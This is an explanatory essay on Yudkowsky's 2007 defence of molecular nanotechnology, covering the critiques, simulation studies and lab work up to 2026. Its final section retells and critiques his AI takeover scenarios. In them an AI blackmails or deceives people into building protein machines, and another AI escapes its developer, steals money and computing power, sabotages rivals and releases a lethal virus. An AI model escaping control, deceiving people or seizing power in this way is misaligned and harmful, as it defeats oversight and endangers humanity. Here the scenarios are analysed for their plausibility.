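# Yudkowsky's "Is Molecular Nanotechnology 'Scientific'?" and reasoning about untested technology

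## What the 2007 essay argues

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building machines with atomic precision by guiding molecules into place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). No one has yet built such a machine, and some critics have concluded from this that the subject is pseudoscience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, replied to them in a short essay, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 August 2007. He argued that belief in Drexler's machines was not yet scientific but was still reasonable, and that denying their possibility on a whim was irrational.

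### Drexler's proposal

The main device in *Engines of Creation* is the "assembler". Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint Drexler's sketch of one, which shows a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and triggers the arm's motions. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm moves groups of atoms onto an unfinished structure, where chemical reactions bond them. Drexler expected assemblers to join atoms in "virtually any stable pattern". He also wrote in *Engines* that they could not build everything that could exist, but people remembered the more sweeping phrase. When Drexler (2005) wrote to the blog Nanobot, a reader quoted it back at him.

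*Nanosystems* makes a narrower case. In a grant-maker's interview notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes the earlier book as using a less conservative standard of proof and the later one as arguing that a limited range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle. The goal is now a nanofactory, a desktop-sized or larger system of molecular machines that would take in simple molecules and build whatever a data file specifies, including the parts of further nanofactories. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, the molecules drift in a solution and meet by chance. The products would be stiff, strongly bonded solids such as diamond, which advocates call "diamondoid", though chemists use that word for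 a particular family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

Drexler estimates the factory's speed from how fast parts move through it. If they move at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart, 100 million pass a given point each second, and one device could carry out that many reactions. Drexler divides by 100 to allow for everything else the factory must do, which leaves a million operations per second. At that rate, given enough power and cooling, a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. This is less strange than it sounds, because each device performs a billion operations in that time, and a cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side, about the size of the larger devices, contains fewer than 200 million atoms.

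Hostile reactions came early. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) wrote under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". Six years later, *Scientific American* ran a sceptical report, *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996). The Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, put an angry reader's letter about the report on its website. According to the letter, Stix likened conference-goers to acolytes and the field to "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's name for work that looks like science but has none of its substance. In its *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, Foresight complained mainly that the magazine had offered no technical content to support its view.

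### Scientific and rational belief

Yudkowsky asks readers to start with *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), an essay he had written two days earlier. In its opening example, a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a man named Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's organised crime. The commissioner is much more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false, so the remark is rational evidence, meaning an observation that ought to shift the odds, and you would be foolish to insult Wilkinsen. Yet no court should jail him on the commissioner's word. Courts exclude such evidence on purpose, because a police force that could imprison people on its say-so would soon abuse the power.

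Yudkowsky argues that science works the same way. Scientists want a "protected pool" of especially reliable beliefs, so they admit only generalizations that anyone can test by experiment without trusting an authority. This excludes many reasonable beliefs. Yudkowsky was wearing white socks as he wrote and could have sworn to it in court, but no reader could check by experiment. It is also reasonable to believe that Alexander the Great existed, but that belief depends on the word of Plutarch and others.

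Predictions are harder to classify, and they are the case that matters for nanotechnology. The statement that the Sun will rise on a given day next month follows from models of the Solar System that anyone can test, and it would be foolish to bet against it. Yudkowsky still hesitates to call it a scientific belief. He asks why scientists would run an experiment if they already had the "scientific belief" about how it will turn out, and he prefers to speak of a theory's prediction. He treats the nanofactory the same way, as an inference from laws that physicists have tested.

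### The argument

Yudkowsky examines the claim that it is physically possible to build diamondoid machines that repair living cells. He begins with what he thinks Drexler would say, that such machines are extrapolations from standard physics. The designs require no new force or unknown kind of matter.

From this he draws a dilemma for the sceptic. If a computer simulation shows a molecular gear turning smoothly, and the sceptic says that real atoms in that arrangement would do something else, then the sceptic either knows of a flaw in the simulation or is inventing their "own laws of physics". The dilemma has force only against someone who disputes how a finished gear would behave. A chemist can accept the simulation and still doubt that anyone could put the gear together. The word "construct" in the original statement covers both whether the gear could work and whether it could be made.

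The essay's central premise is that when two generalizations conflict, the deeper one should win. Before 1903, an observer could have said that all powered flying machines crash, and every case on record would have agreed. If that record were enough to settle the matter, the Wright brothers' attempt would have been pseudoscience. Yudkowsky calls "flying machines crash" a surface generalization, a verbal summary of past cases. A quantitative theory of aerodynamics is a deep generalization. It can be used to calculate how each earlier machine crashed, and the same equations, given the dimensions of the Wright Flyer, predict that it will fly, and how high and how fast. Yudkowsky gives deep generalizations strict precedence because they account for all the evidence behind the surface rule and also identify the case where the rule fails. He allows that there may be no new kinds of quark left to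 find, but says that larger arrangements of matter keep producing novelties.

"No one has ever seen a non-biological nanomachine" is then another surface generalization, and it cannot overrule the physical models behind the simulated gear.

The example simplifies the history. Yudkowsky writes "if you have" such a theory, but the Wrights did not quite have one. Published figures for lift had misled them, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure their own. The general laws of air and motion allowed for flight, as the argument requires, but the brothers needed experiments to get numbers they could trust.

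Yudkowsky's account of evidence also supports a more exact conclusion than the one he states. If molecular machines are impossible, nobody would have seen one by 2007, but the same is probably true if they are possible and very hard to make with present tools. Never having seen one is therefore very weak evidence that they are impossible. For example, someone who starts at even odds, and thinks there was a 10% chance that somebody would have built one by then if they were possible, should lower the probability that they are possible from 50% to about 47%. The evidence would become stronger if many capable people tried for decades and failed.

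### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky spends nearly as long limiting his defence of Drexler as making it. He says "It's possible to construct a nanofactory" is not a scientific belief and will not become one until somebody constructs a nanofactory. The best extrapolation from present knowledge can still be false. No one has calculated, atom by atom, how a whole nanofactory would be put together and run. A gear is small enough to simulate, but the step from gears to a factory relies on qualitative, abstract reasoning, which sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories. Drexler's argument may contain a hidden flaw according to known science, and critics are welcome to look for it. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had already argued on scientific grounds in the Drexler–Smalley debate that assemblers were physically impossible. Nothing in the essay counts against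 that type of objection. Yudkowsky finally describes the belief that a nanofactory is possible as "merely a best guess".

These concessions matter more than they seem to, because a nanofactory has many parts. If it needed twenty mechanisms, each with an independent 95% chance of working as designed, the chance that all of them would work would be about 36%. Real failures would not be independent, and designers could try another mechanism if one failed, so this figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate. But it shows how someone could be fairly confident in each calculation in *Nanosystems* and much less confident that the factory would work. Yudkowsky never says how probable his best guess is, and his use of "rational" could mean anything from a slight lean to near certainty.

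### Exploratory engineering

Drexler had seen this difficulty, and he describes a method for dealing with it in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. He calls it "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering", meaning the analysis of devices that physics permits but no one can yet build. Phoenix (2004) defends the method at length in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Chris Phoenix was then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group. He explains that exploratory engineers cannot test their designs, so they compensate with strict rules for rejecting them. They reject any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. The remaining designs should give a cautious estimate of the least that future engineers could achieve.

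An engineer with three candidate mechanisms for a job has an advantage over a scientist who doesn't know which of three rival theories is true, because the engineer needs only one mechanism to work. If each has an even chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Alternatives can therefore offset some of the risk that accumulates when a design has many parts, as long as no single hidden error makes them all fail.

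Phoenix and Yudkowsky both think that a scientist who calls the machines impossible without naming an error is being unscientific, but they differ on what the scientist should say instead. Phoenix wants the scientist to say "I don't know" and wait to see whether the engineering works. He considers the designs a matter for engineers, and thinks scientists may check them for mistakes but should not accept them. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, a scientist can decline to add the nanofactory to the protected pool and still personally think it more likely than not. Yudkowsky's version seems more useful, since people who fund research or worry about weapons have to act on some estimate before the engineers have results.

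Neither position concerns when the technology will arrive. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, an early defence of the method, insists that its purpose is to find out what people can build, not to forecast that they will. The economist Robin Hanson (2013), in *My Critique Of Drexler*, agrees with Drexler that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing, but says we can infer little from this about how fast it will arrive. He guesses that it will take another one to three centuries, and accuses Drexler of assuming a sudden arrival without arguing for it.

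### Objections

Some of Yudkowsky's first readers thought he was attacking a position nobody held. One commenter searched Google for the phrase "nanotech is pseudoscience" and got no results. The same commenter knew of many specific, science-based criticisms and feared the essay would discredit them by association. That fear is understandable, but Yudkowsky explicitly exempts such criticisms, and the attitude he describes did exist. Another commenter in the same thread called Drexler's work "pseudoscientific speculation", or perhaps scientific speculation "with a little more convincing". Open Philanthropy's survey of the field also quotes a Royal Society report that dismissed molecular manufacturing because a search of peer-reviewed work had found "no evidence of the possibility" of machines like Drexler's. That comes close to "never seen, therefore doubtful", though Drexler faced stronger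 opposition than this.

A commenter on the nanotechnology essay thought that asking whether something is "scientific" mostly obscures the key issues. Another, commenting on the earlier essay, had suspected Yudkowsky of restricting the word to reward behaviour he approved of. Yudkowsky largely grants the point. He says in the earlier essay that asking whether his definition is true is not a well-formed question, and he replied in the comments that the cry "That isn't science!" has done more harm than good, because people imagine an objective standard that their opponents are flouting. He would rather they argue openly about which standards are useful. The dispute can be stated without the word. Everyone agrees that nobody has demonstrated a nanofactory, and the claim worth arguing about is that established physics suggests one could work. The objection is therefore sound against the essay's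 title but doesn't affect its reasoning about deep and surface generalizations.

The commenter who spoke of pseudoscientific speculation also argued that the burden of proof lies with the claimant. The designers of LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, extended curves that experimenters had already established, whereas Drexler, the commenter wrote, applies scaling laws to a kind of molecular cooperation that has no precedent. (The same comment lists as a warning sign that Drexler took his doctorate thirty years earlier, but MIT awarded it for Drexler (1991), *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*.) If the burden is to prove that nanotechnology is science, the objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who says that it isn't. A burden of proof is a rule for admitting beliefs to the protected pool, and someone who only wants to know the odds has to weigh both sides,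 whoever spoke first. But the remark about curves deserves a better answer than the essay gives. Yudkowsky credits deep laws with "absolute universality", and the laws of quantum mechanics may have it. Scaling rules and simulation programs only approximate those laws. People have checked these approximations over some range of cases, and outside that range they can fail without any new physics.

Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of futurist movements, had made a different complaint two months before Yudkowsky wrote. Carrico's *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007) responds to another blogger's report that Drexler had "proudly claimed" that his ideas were feasible because no one had disproved them. Carrico says he had not seen the original statement, but that if Drexler did argue that way, it was a textbook appeal to ignorance, which mistakes the lack of a refutation for support. He is also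 unconvinced by a popular argument from biology. A commenter had told the blogger that living cells already contain molecular machines, and that Drexler is merely proposing "artificial, programmable ribosomes" (ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins). Carrico grants that the analogy has some merit, but thinks it can't prove feasibility because the gap between organisms and Drexler's machines is exactly what the advocates need to close.

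Yudkowsky's essay mostly escapes the charge because it offers positive grounds, the physics from which Drexler reasons. Other defenders were less careful. The New Atlantis wrote that no one had been able to "sustain a scientific case" against Drexler since he first presented his ideas rigorously. Phoenix says much the same, but concludes only that scientists who declare the machines unworkable are probably behaving improperly.

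Critics' failure to point out errors can be evidence that work is sound if competent people have looked for them, but it is very weak evidence if they have ignored the work. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences did look briefly, giving the subject four pages in a review that Congress had requested. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It also refused to treat them as a reliable guide to what future manufacturing systems could do, saying that no one could yet predict those systems' error rates, speed or efficiency, and it recommended funding experiments.

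## How well calculation predicts molecular machines

Yudkowsky's argument depends on trustworthy simulations of machines nobody has built. In his dilemma, the sceptic's only respectable reply to the simulated gear is to name a flaw in the simulation, and informed critics have mostly done so. They accept quantum mechanics but object to the approximations that make it computable, and to what the simulations leave out, such as the rest of the machine.

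### Two ways to simulate atoms

Physicists know the equations that govern a molecular gear, but they can't solve them exactly for anything so large. The quantum state of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates at once, so the work grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory avoids this by using the electron density n, the average number of electrons around each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates. In the form most chemists use, the energy is a sum of four terms:

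E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + X[n]

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and J is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. X covers everything else. A correct formula for X exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so every practical calculation uses an approximation.

Molecular dynamics simulates how the atoms move. The program calculates the force on each atom from how the energy would change if the atom moved, uses those forces to work out where every atom will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and repeats. The forces can come from density functional theory, which is slow, or from simpler formulas that chemists have fitted to earlier data, which are faster but less reliable when bonds break.

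Small errors in a calculated energy barrier cause large errors in the predicted reaction rate, because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold. For comparison, breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes roughly 3.6 eV. Muireall, a pseudonymous critic who listed weak points in *Nanosystems* in a forum comment, adds that simulations based on quantum theory are hard to extend beyond picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At Drexler's rate of a million operations per second, one operation lasts a million picoseconds.

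### Placing two carbon atoms on diamond

In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. In 2004 they and two co-authors, Mann and Peng, published calculations for one basic step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Freitas's patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* includes the same investigation as a worked example. The patent also reports what happens when a pair lands in the wrong place, which sets limits on how precise the placement has to be.

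The tool is a small molecule, a diamondoid in the chemists' sense. Two of its corner atoms are germanium or silicon instead of carbon, and these hold the carbon pair. A machine would lower the tool until the pair bonded to the diamond, then pull the tool away, leaving the pair behind. A computational physicist who went through the paper in 2023 compared this to a bricklayer who has to glue a hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip the hand off.

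Mann and colleagues calculated that bonding the tool's carbon pair to the diamond lowers the energy by about 3 eV, so the pair attaches readily. Withdrawing the tool without the pair takes about 5 eV. A machine could supply that energy by pulling, but pulling doesn't select which bonds break, and pulling the pair back off the diamond takes less energy than withdrawing the tool without it. In their molecular dynamics runs, the germanium tool failed four times in five and the silicon tool failed every time. They thought the design was good enough for a proof of concept, though not for manufacturing. They also found problems with using many tools together, since two tools that met would fuse through their carbon pairs, and a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour.

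Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, studied the problem again using molecular dynamics, with forces calculated from density functional theory. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work used more than 100,000 processor hours, and the germanium tool now placed the pair successfully at room temperature and at 80 kelvin (about −193 °C). The physicist found it strange that the atoms reliably ended up in the higher-energy state. One possible explanation is that a steady pull breaks whichever bond needs the least force, and that force depends on how steeply the energy rises as the bond stretches, so a bond that takes more energy to break can still break first.

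Overlapping teams had started from the same physical laws and reached different answers about the same tool, so a single simulated success doesn't prove that a machine would run. Reliability is even harder to establish. A hundred successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that a tool fails less than about 3% of the time, and each device in Drexler's factory would perform a million operations every second. But the calculations also identified specific ways in which an unbuilt tool would fail, which is something Yudkowsky expects of deep theories.

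### The Nottingham experiments

The only experimental group to join the collaboration was led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of molecular nanotechnology, he called even the reaction that Mann and colleagues had simulated "practically near-impossible" and asked how one tool was supposed to locate another. He had also lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the probe.

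The Nottingham project started in 2008 and used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a surface and a very sharp tip held close to it. After about ten months the group had only a few poorly resolved images of diamond, and it moved on to silicon. Moriarty later explained that the tip caused much of the difficulty. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, which leaves it coated with silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and move it back. Heating silicon to about 1,200 °C also produces a clean, flat surface, whereas a good diamond surface takes a lot of work to prepare.

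The group had more success on silicon, where it used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported both outcomes while the work was under way, and noted that Moriarty was still sceptical of molecular manufacturing.

The Nottingham experiments never got far enough to test whether the simulated reaction works, so they don't refute the calculation. They are evidence about whether people can get from present tools to such machines. Not knowing how to repair the tip was enough to stop the project, and even a perfectly accurate simulation of a tool touching diamond would not have shown how to do it.

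### Smalley's fingers

Smalley's objections were about chemistry. He argued that an assembler would need a "finger" for every atom it had to control, and that there isn't room for that many. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that atoms would bond to the fingers and not come off, which was the "sticky fingers" problem. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces the letters in which the two debated these objections.

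Drexler replied that proposed assemblers have no such fingers. They position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, as in other chemistry. Smalley then took up Drexler's comparison with enzymes, arguing that assemblers using something like enzymes would need water, and that chemistry in water can't make silicon crystals or steel. (He overstated the need for water, since chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s.) Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would control where molecules meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, designers could change the conditions or choose another product.

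Smalley's last letter contains a better argument than the one about fingers. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. The reactions that would work reliably might make up "a very, very short list".

Yudkowsky says that Smalley invented an unworkable design and attacked that. That fairly describes Smalley's original argument but not his last letter. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, also thinks Drexler won. He cites a Japanese group that in 2003 used purely mechanical force to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin. This result disproves any claim that sticky atoms make such placement impossible. But it adds only one entry to Smalley's list, and the carbon pair that came back up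 with its tool in 2004 shows that sticking can defeat a particular design. A nanofactory needs enough working reactions to build its own parts, though not every reaction has to work.

### Heat and the motion of whole machines

Many of Muireall's objections concern measurements and simulations made since *Nanosystems* came out in 1992. Nested carbon nanotubes are among the best candidates for molecular bearings, but their friction seems to be orders of magnitude worse than Drexler's figures. Edges appear to contribute a lot to friction at this scale, and the effect is hard to calculate in simulations. Friction produces heat, and Muireall considers the book generally weak on heat loss and cooling. Muireall thinks the theoretical minimum energy loss for a stiff vibrating part leaves room for good machines, if anyone can get close to it.

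Muireall also complains that *Nanosystems* mostly analyses isolated parts and the surfaces where they meet, and that the outlook is much worse when the motion of the whole assembly is considered. Heat makes any springy object jiggle by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jiggles by about 0.02 nanometres. If it can tolerate an error of 0.1 nanometres, it will exceed that limit about one time in a million. But if the object it is building sits on a support with a stiffness of only 1 newton per metre, the combined jiggle is about 0.07 nanometres, and the arm misses about one time in seven. These stiffnesses are only illustrative, and a designer could brace the support. Still, someone who simulated only the arm, even with correct physics, would underestimate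 the error rate by a factor of more than 100,000.

Muireall doesn't conclude that the whole idea is impossible. Muireall wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold improvement on biology in making typical biological products, but thinks a system that could make a broad range of products would be much harder to achieve.

### Machines that copy themselves

In April 2023, the pseudonymous blogger bhauth made a broader case against microscopic machines that copy themselves and outperform living cells. Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures takes highly reactive ingredients that would destroy any enzyme, so the work needs a vacuum. But a machine that copies itself must keep taking in raw material, and gas would leak in with it. bhauth thinks pumps small enough to remove the gas would use too much energy and may not be possible at all. Without liquid inside, the parts would clump together,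 because surface attractions are relatively much stronger at small scales. Carbon atoms also can't be removed from diamond at low temperature, so it isn't clear how a machine with a diamond shell would divide.

According to bhauth, rigid positioning arms don't help, because a rigid arm gives no signal that a reaction has happened unless its tip changes shape, and a tip flexible enough to do that shakes too much to place anything precisely. This seems too strong. An atomic force microscope can detect a new bond from the change in force on a stiff tip, although it needs a large instrument around the tip.

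One reader replied that bhauth barely engages with *Nanosystems*, and that a machine which delivers each molecule to the right spot doesn't need catalysts that pick molecules out of a mixture. Drexler had told Smalley that nanofactories contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A factory a metre across could instead sit in an ordinary vacuum chamber and receive purified ingredients from outside, which would avoid the problems with leaks and tiny pumps. So bhauth's case is fairly strong against machines that operate in the open, as bacteria do, but much weaker against a nanofactory.

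### The dispute over "static cling"

All these critics argue from physics in some detail. Yudkowsky's own comparison of biology with machinery shows the risk of reasoning from physics in words alone. For about fifteen years he told audiences that living things are weak because van der Waals forces hold proteins together, whereas better machines would use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Van der Waals forces are weak electrical attractions between neighbouring atoms or molecules, and Yudkowsky likened them to static cling.

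In December 2023 the physicist who had reviewed the carbon-placement paper called this false. A protein is a long chain whose links are all covalent. The chain folds into a particular shape, held in place by hydrogen bonds, the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, van der Waals forces and sometimes further covalent links. Covalent bonds take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break, hydrogen bonds about 10, and van der Waals attractions between 0.4 and 4.

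Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He agreed that saying biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling was "badly put because lignin" (a covalently linked component of wood), and promised to stop using that phrasing. He also granted that the individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, so bone's weakness has more to do with irregularities and fault lines than with bond energy. When another commenter pointed out that diamond is brittle, he said he hadn't expected a diamond rod to break before a bone under a sudden blow, and that this would change which metaphors he considered valid.

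Yudkowsky kept his main claim that physics permits molecular machinery far stronger than biology's. He maintained that evolution, which works by small mutations, has missed such machinery because the designs need several coordinated changes at once. He also still thought static cling was the right first thing to tell an audience that knows no chemistry.

He had a point about folding. One commenter put the energy that keeps a typical protein folded at 21 to 63 kilojoules per mole, less than the energy of a single covalent bond, and a protein that unfolds usually stops working. A protein engineer in the discussion thought the analogy was factually wrong but good at conveying this.

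The rule about weakest links is a poor theory of strength, however. bhauth's main complaint in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* is that Yudkowsky confuses the strength of bonds with the strength of materials. Large objects usually fail because cracks spread through them, and many weak bonds side by side can carry a heavy load, as they do between wood fibres. Manufactured diamond films have broken at tensions between 230 and 410 megapascals, and bhauth notes that carbon fibre is stronger. *Nanosystems* lists components with tensile strengths above 50,000 megapascals among its goals. A commenter replied that atomically precise construction could avoid the flaws where cracks begin and so bring a material much closer to its theoretical strength. That is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the disputed manufacturing technology is feasible.

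They also disagreed about why no animal has diamond bones. Yudkowsky saw little reason why enzymes that make diamond would be physically difficult, and suggested that diamond bones might just not have evolved because three things had to go right at the same time. According to bhauth, the obstacle is chemical. A carbon atom inside diamond bonds to four other carbons, and attaching the fourth requires intermediates too reactive for enzymes to stabilise. A biochemist who had doubted this came to think that making diamond with enzymes would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible.

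By the standards of Yudkowsky's own essay, "the weakest bond sets the strength" is a surface generalization. It is a verbal summary that sounds like physics but fails for bone and wood, while a quantitative account of cracks and loads holds for both. The episode justifies his 2007 warning about qualitative reasoning, but it doesn't show that stronger machines are impossible.

### Laboratory work up to 2026

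Rintamaki divides the path to a nanofactory into five steps: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. In 2024 only the first was complete. Researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and the Japanese silicon experiment followed in 2003. Other groups improved their control of single atoms over the next two decades, and in 2016 one built a rewritable memory that stored a kilobyte in the positions of atoms on a surface. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Rintamaki concluded that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* holds up well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would be slower and weaker than the book suggests, but that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments.

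In May 2026, Clarcia, Enright and colleagues (2026) announced that they had controlled both the position and the chemistry of a mechanosynthetic process at the same time. The team works at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa and includes Freitas and Merkle. Their result bears directly on Smalley's last objection, that pushing molecules together rarely gives the reaction you want. It also makes the 2023 judgement of the physicist who reviewed the field, that diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", look premature for mechanosynthesis in general. The team still describes complete control over placement and bonding on surfaces as a central challenge, and a factory would need to repeat such reactions reliably, in three dimensions, with many tools working at once.

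Other researchers build molecular devices in liquid, without pressing atoms into place. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid little explicit attention to Drexler's goal but were actively developing DNA nanotechnology, which might help to reach it. In DNA origami, which dates from 2006, DNA strands fold themselves into shapes that a designer has chosen. In 2018 one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. By then, chemists in Manchester had made a molecular arm, not from DNA, that picks up a small molecule, carries it to another site and releases it as they change the acidity of the solution. Drexler had proposed in 2003 that engineers begin with soft machines like these to gain limited control over where reactions happen, then build stiffer machines with better control.

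## Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenarios of AI takeover

In August 2006, a year before defending Drexler's machines on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter in which an AI builds them and gains control of the world. He has told versions of this scenario ever since, although nanotechnology has a smaller part in the latest one.

### From 2006 to 2025

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, imagined an AI that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than people. It learns to predict how proteins fold and uses this to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some of which advertised 72-hour delivery. Someone whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled then receives the molecules and mixes them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that works in water,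 like a ribosome, and takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and so on until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week.

Yudkowsky presented the story as merely something he had thought of. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,500 years of thinking in that week, and might find a better plan. It would seek "rapid infrastructure", any means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology was his main example because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. The chapter (Yudkowsky 2008) appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection.

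In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In its takeover scenario, proteins in a beaker form a first nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase in a tweet in September 2021. He later switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, and a critic pointed out that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

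The most recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the plot, as retold in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, steals money and computing power, and sabotages rival projects. It then designs a virus that gives people cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots later replace the lost workers. Sable develops nanotechnology only after three years, once it has turned itself into a superintelligence. It runs many small experiments in parallel and within about a week has artificial "neo-ribosomes" that can build stiffer structures. These lead to self-replicating machines that double in number as often as once an hour.

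In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares confirm that the neo-ribosomes and tiny machines are molecular nanotechnology, and call the technologies they name speculative. Sable invents this nanotechnology only after it has beaten humanity with a virus, robots and ordinary computers, when it has its own laboratories and little reason to hide. Yudkowsky has not given up the faster story, however. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, he and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have gone from its first training run almost straight to superintelligence.

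### Four premises

The version in *AGI Ruin* depends on four claims:

1. Machines like these are physically possible.
2. There is a route to them from existing laboratories, starting with made-to-order proteins.
3. An AI could design each stage with little or no experiment.
4. The work would go quickly, and nobody would notice in time to stop it.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay supports only the claim that molecular nanotechnology is possible. He argues that deep generalizations are more reliable than surface ones, so we should trust physics over the observation that nobody has seen a nanomachine. But physics permits many things that nobody knows how to make, and the essay doesn't address how nanomachines could be developed, what experiments that would require, or how quickly it could happen. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how to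 develop it, or when anyone might.

The remaining claims greatly affect the scenario's probability. Someone who is 90% sure that the machines are possible, and who gives each of the other three claims even odds assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole scenario a probability of about 11%. Yudkowsky would choose higher numbers, since he thinks a superintelligence would find a way around most obstacles, but he would need to justify them with arguments that aren't in the 2007 essay.

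Yudkowsky doesn't explain how a protein machine, which works in water, would build a diamond one, when placing carbon on diamond seems to need a vacuum. The physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 asked how a protein machine would stop two carbon-placing tools from sticking together, and why anyone would want a floppy biological arm to hold a tool that a computer-controlled microscope could hold more steadily. One answer is that the AI could go through several intermediate materials, as Drexler proposed. That is a reasonable research programme, but each extra stage could cause delay.

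One critic of takeover stories questioned their speed. The critic's stronger argument is that people learn to make new things partly by making them badly, with special equipment and materials that take time to obtain. An AI that had to do this in secret, through hired strangers, would be even slower. The critic also pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and that a new aircraft carrier took about ten, but these are poor comparisons for something that could grow in a beaker. Bacteria double in twenty minutes, and the last stages of Yudkowsky's story could be equally fast if the machines worked.

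### Best guesses and lower bounds

In 2007 Yudkowsky called the belief that a nanofactory is possible "merely a best guess". In 2022 he wrote that people had analysed in some detail what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" on nanotechnology's capabilities, and that these bounds were enough for his argument.

Experiments in the intervening fifteen years don't explain the increase in confidence, since the only group in the Nanofactory Collaboration to try mechanosynthesis on diamond had abandoned it for silicon. The one new result he mentions in the passage is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is relevant to the start of the story, where the AI designs proteins, but not to whether diamondoid machines would work.

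The phrase "lower bound" has a legitimate basis in exploratory engineering, but a cautious estimate of a machine's speed is a lower bound only if the machine works. Someone who thinks a nanofactory has a 70% chance of being possible must also accept a 30% chance that the supposed lower bound is too high.

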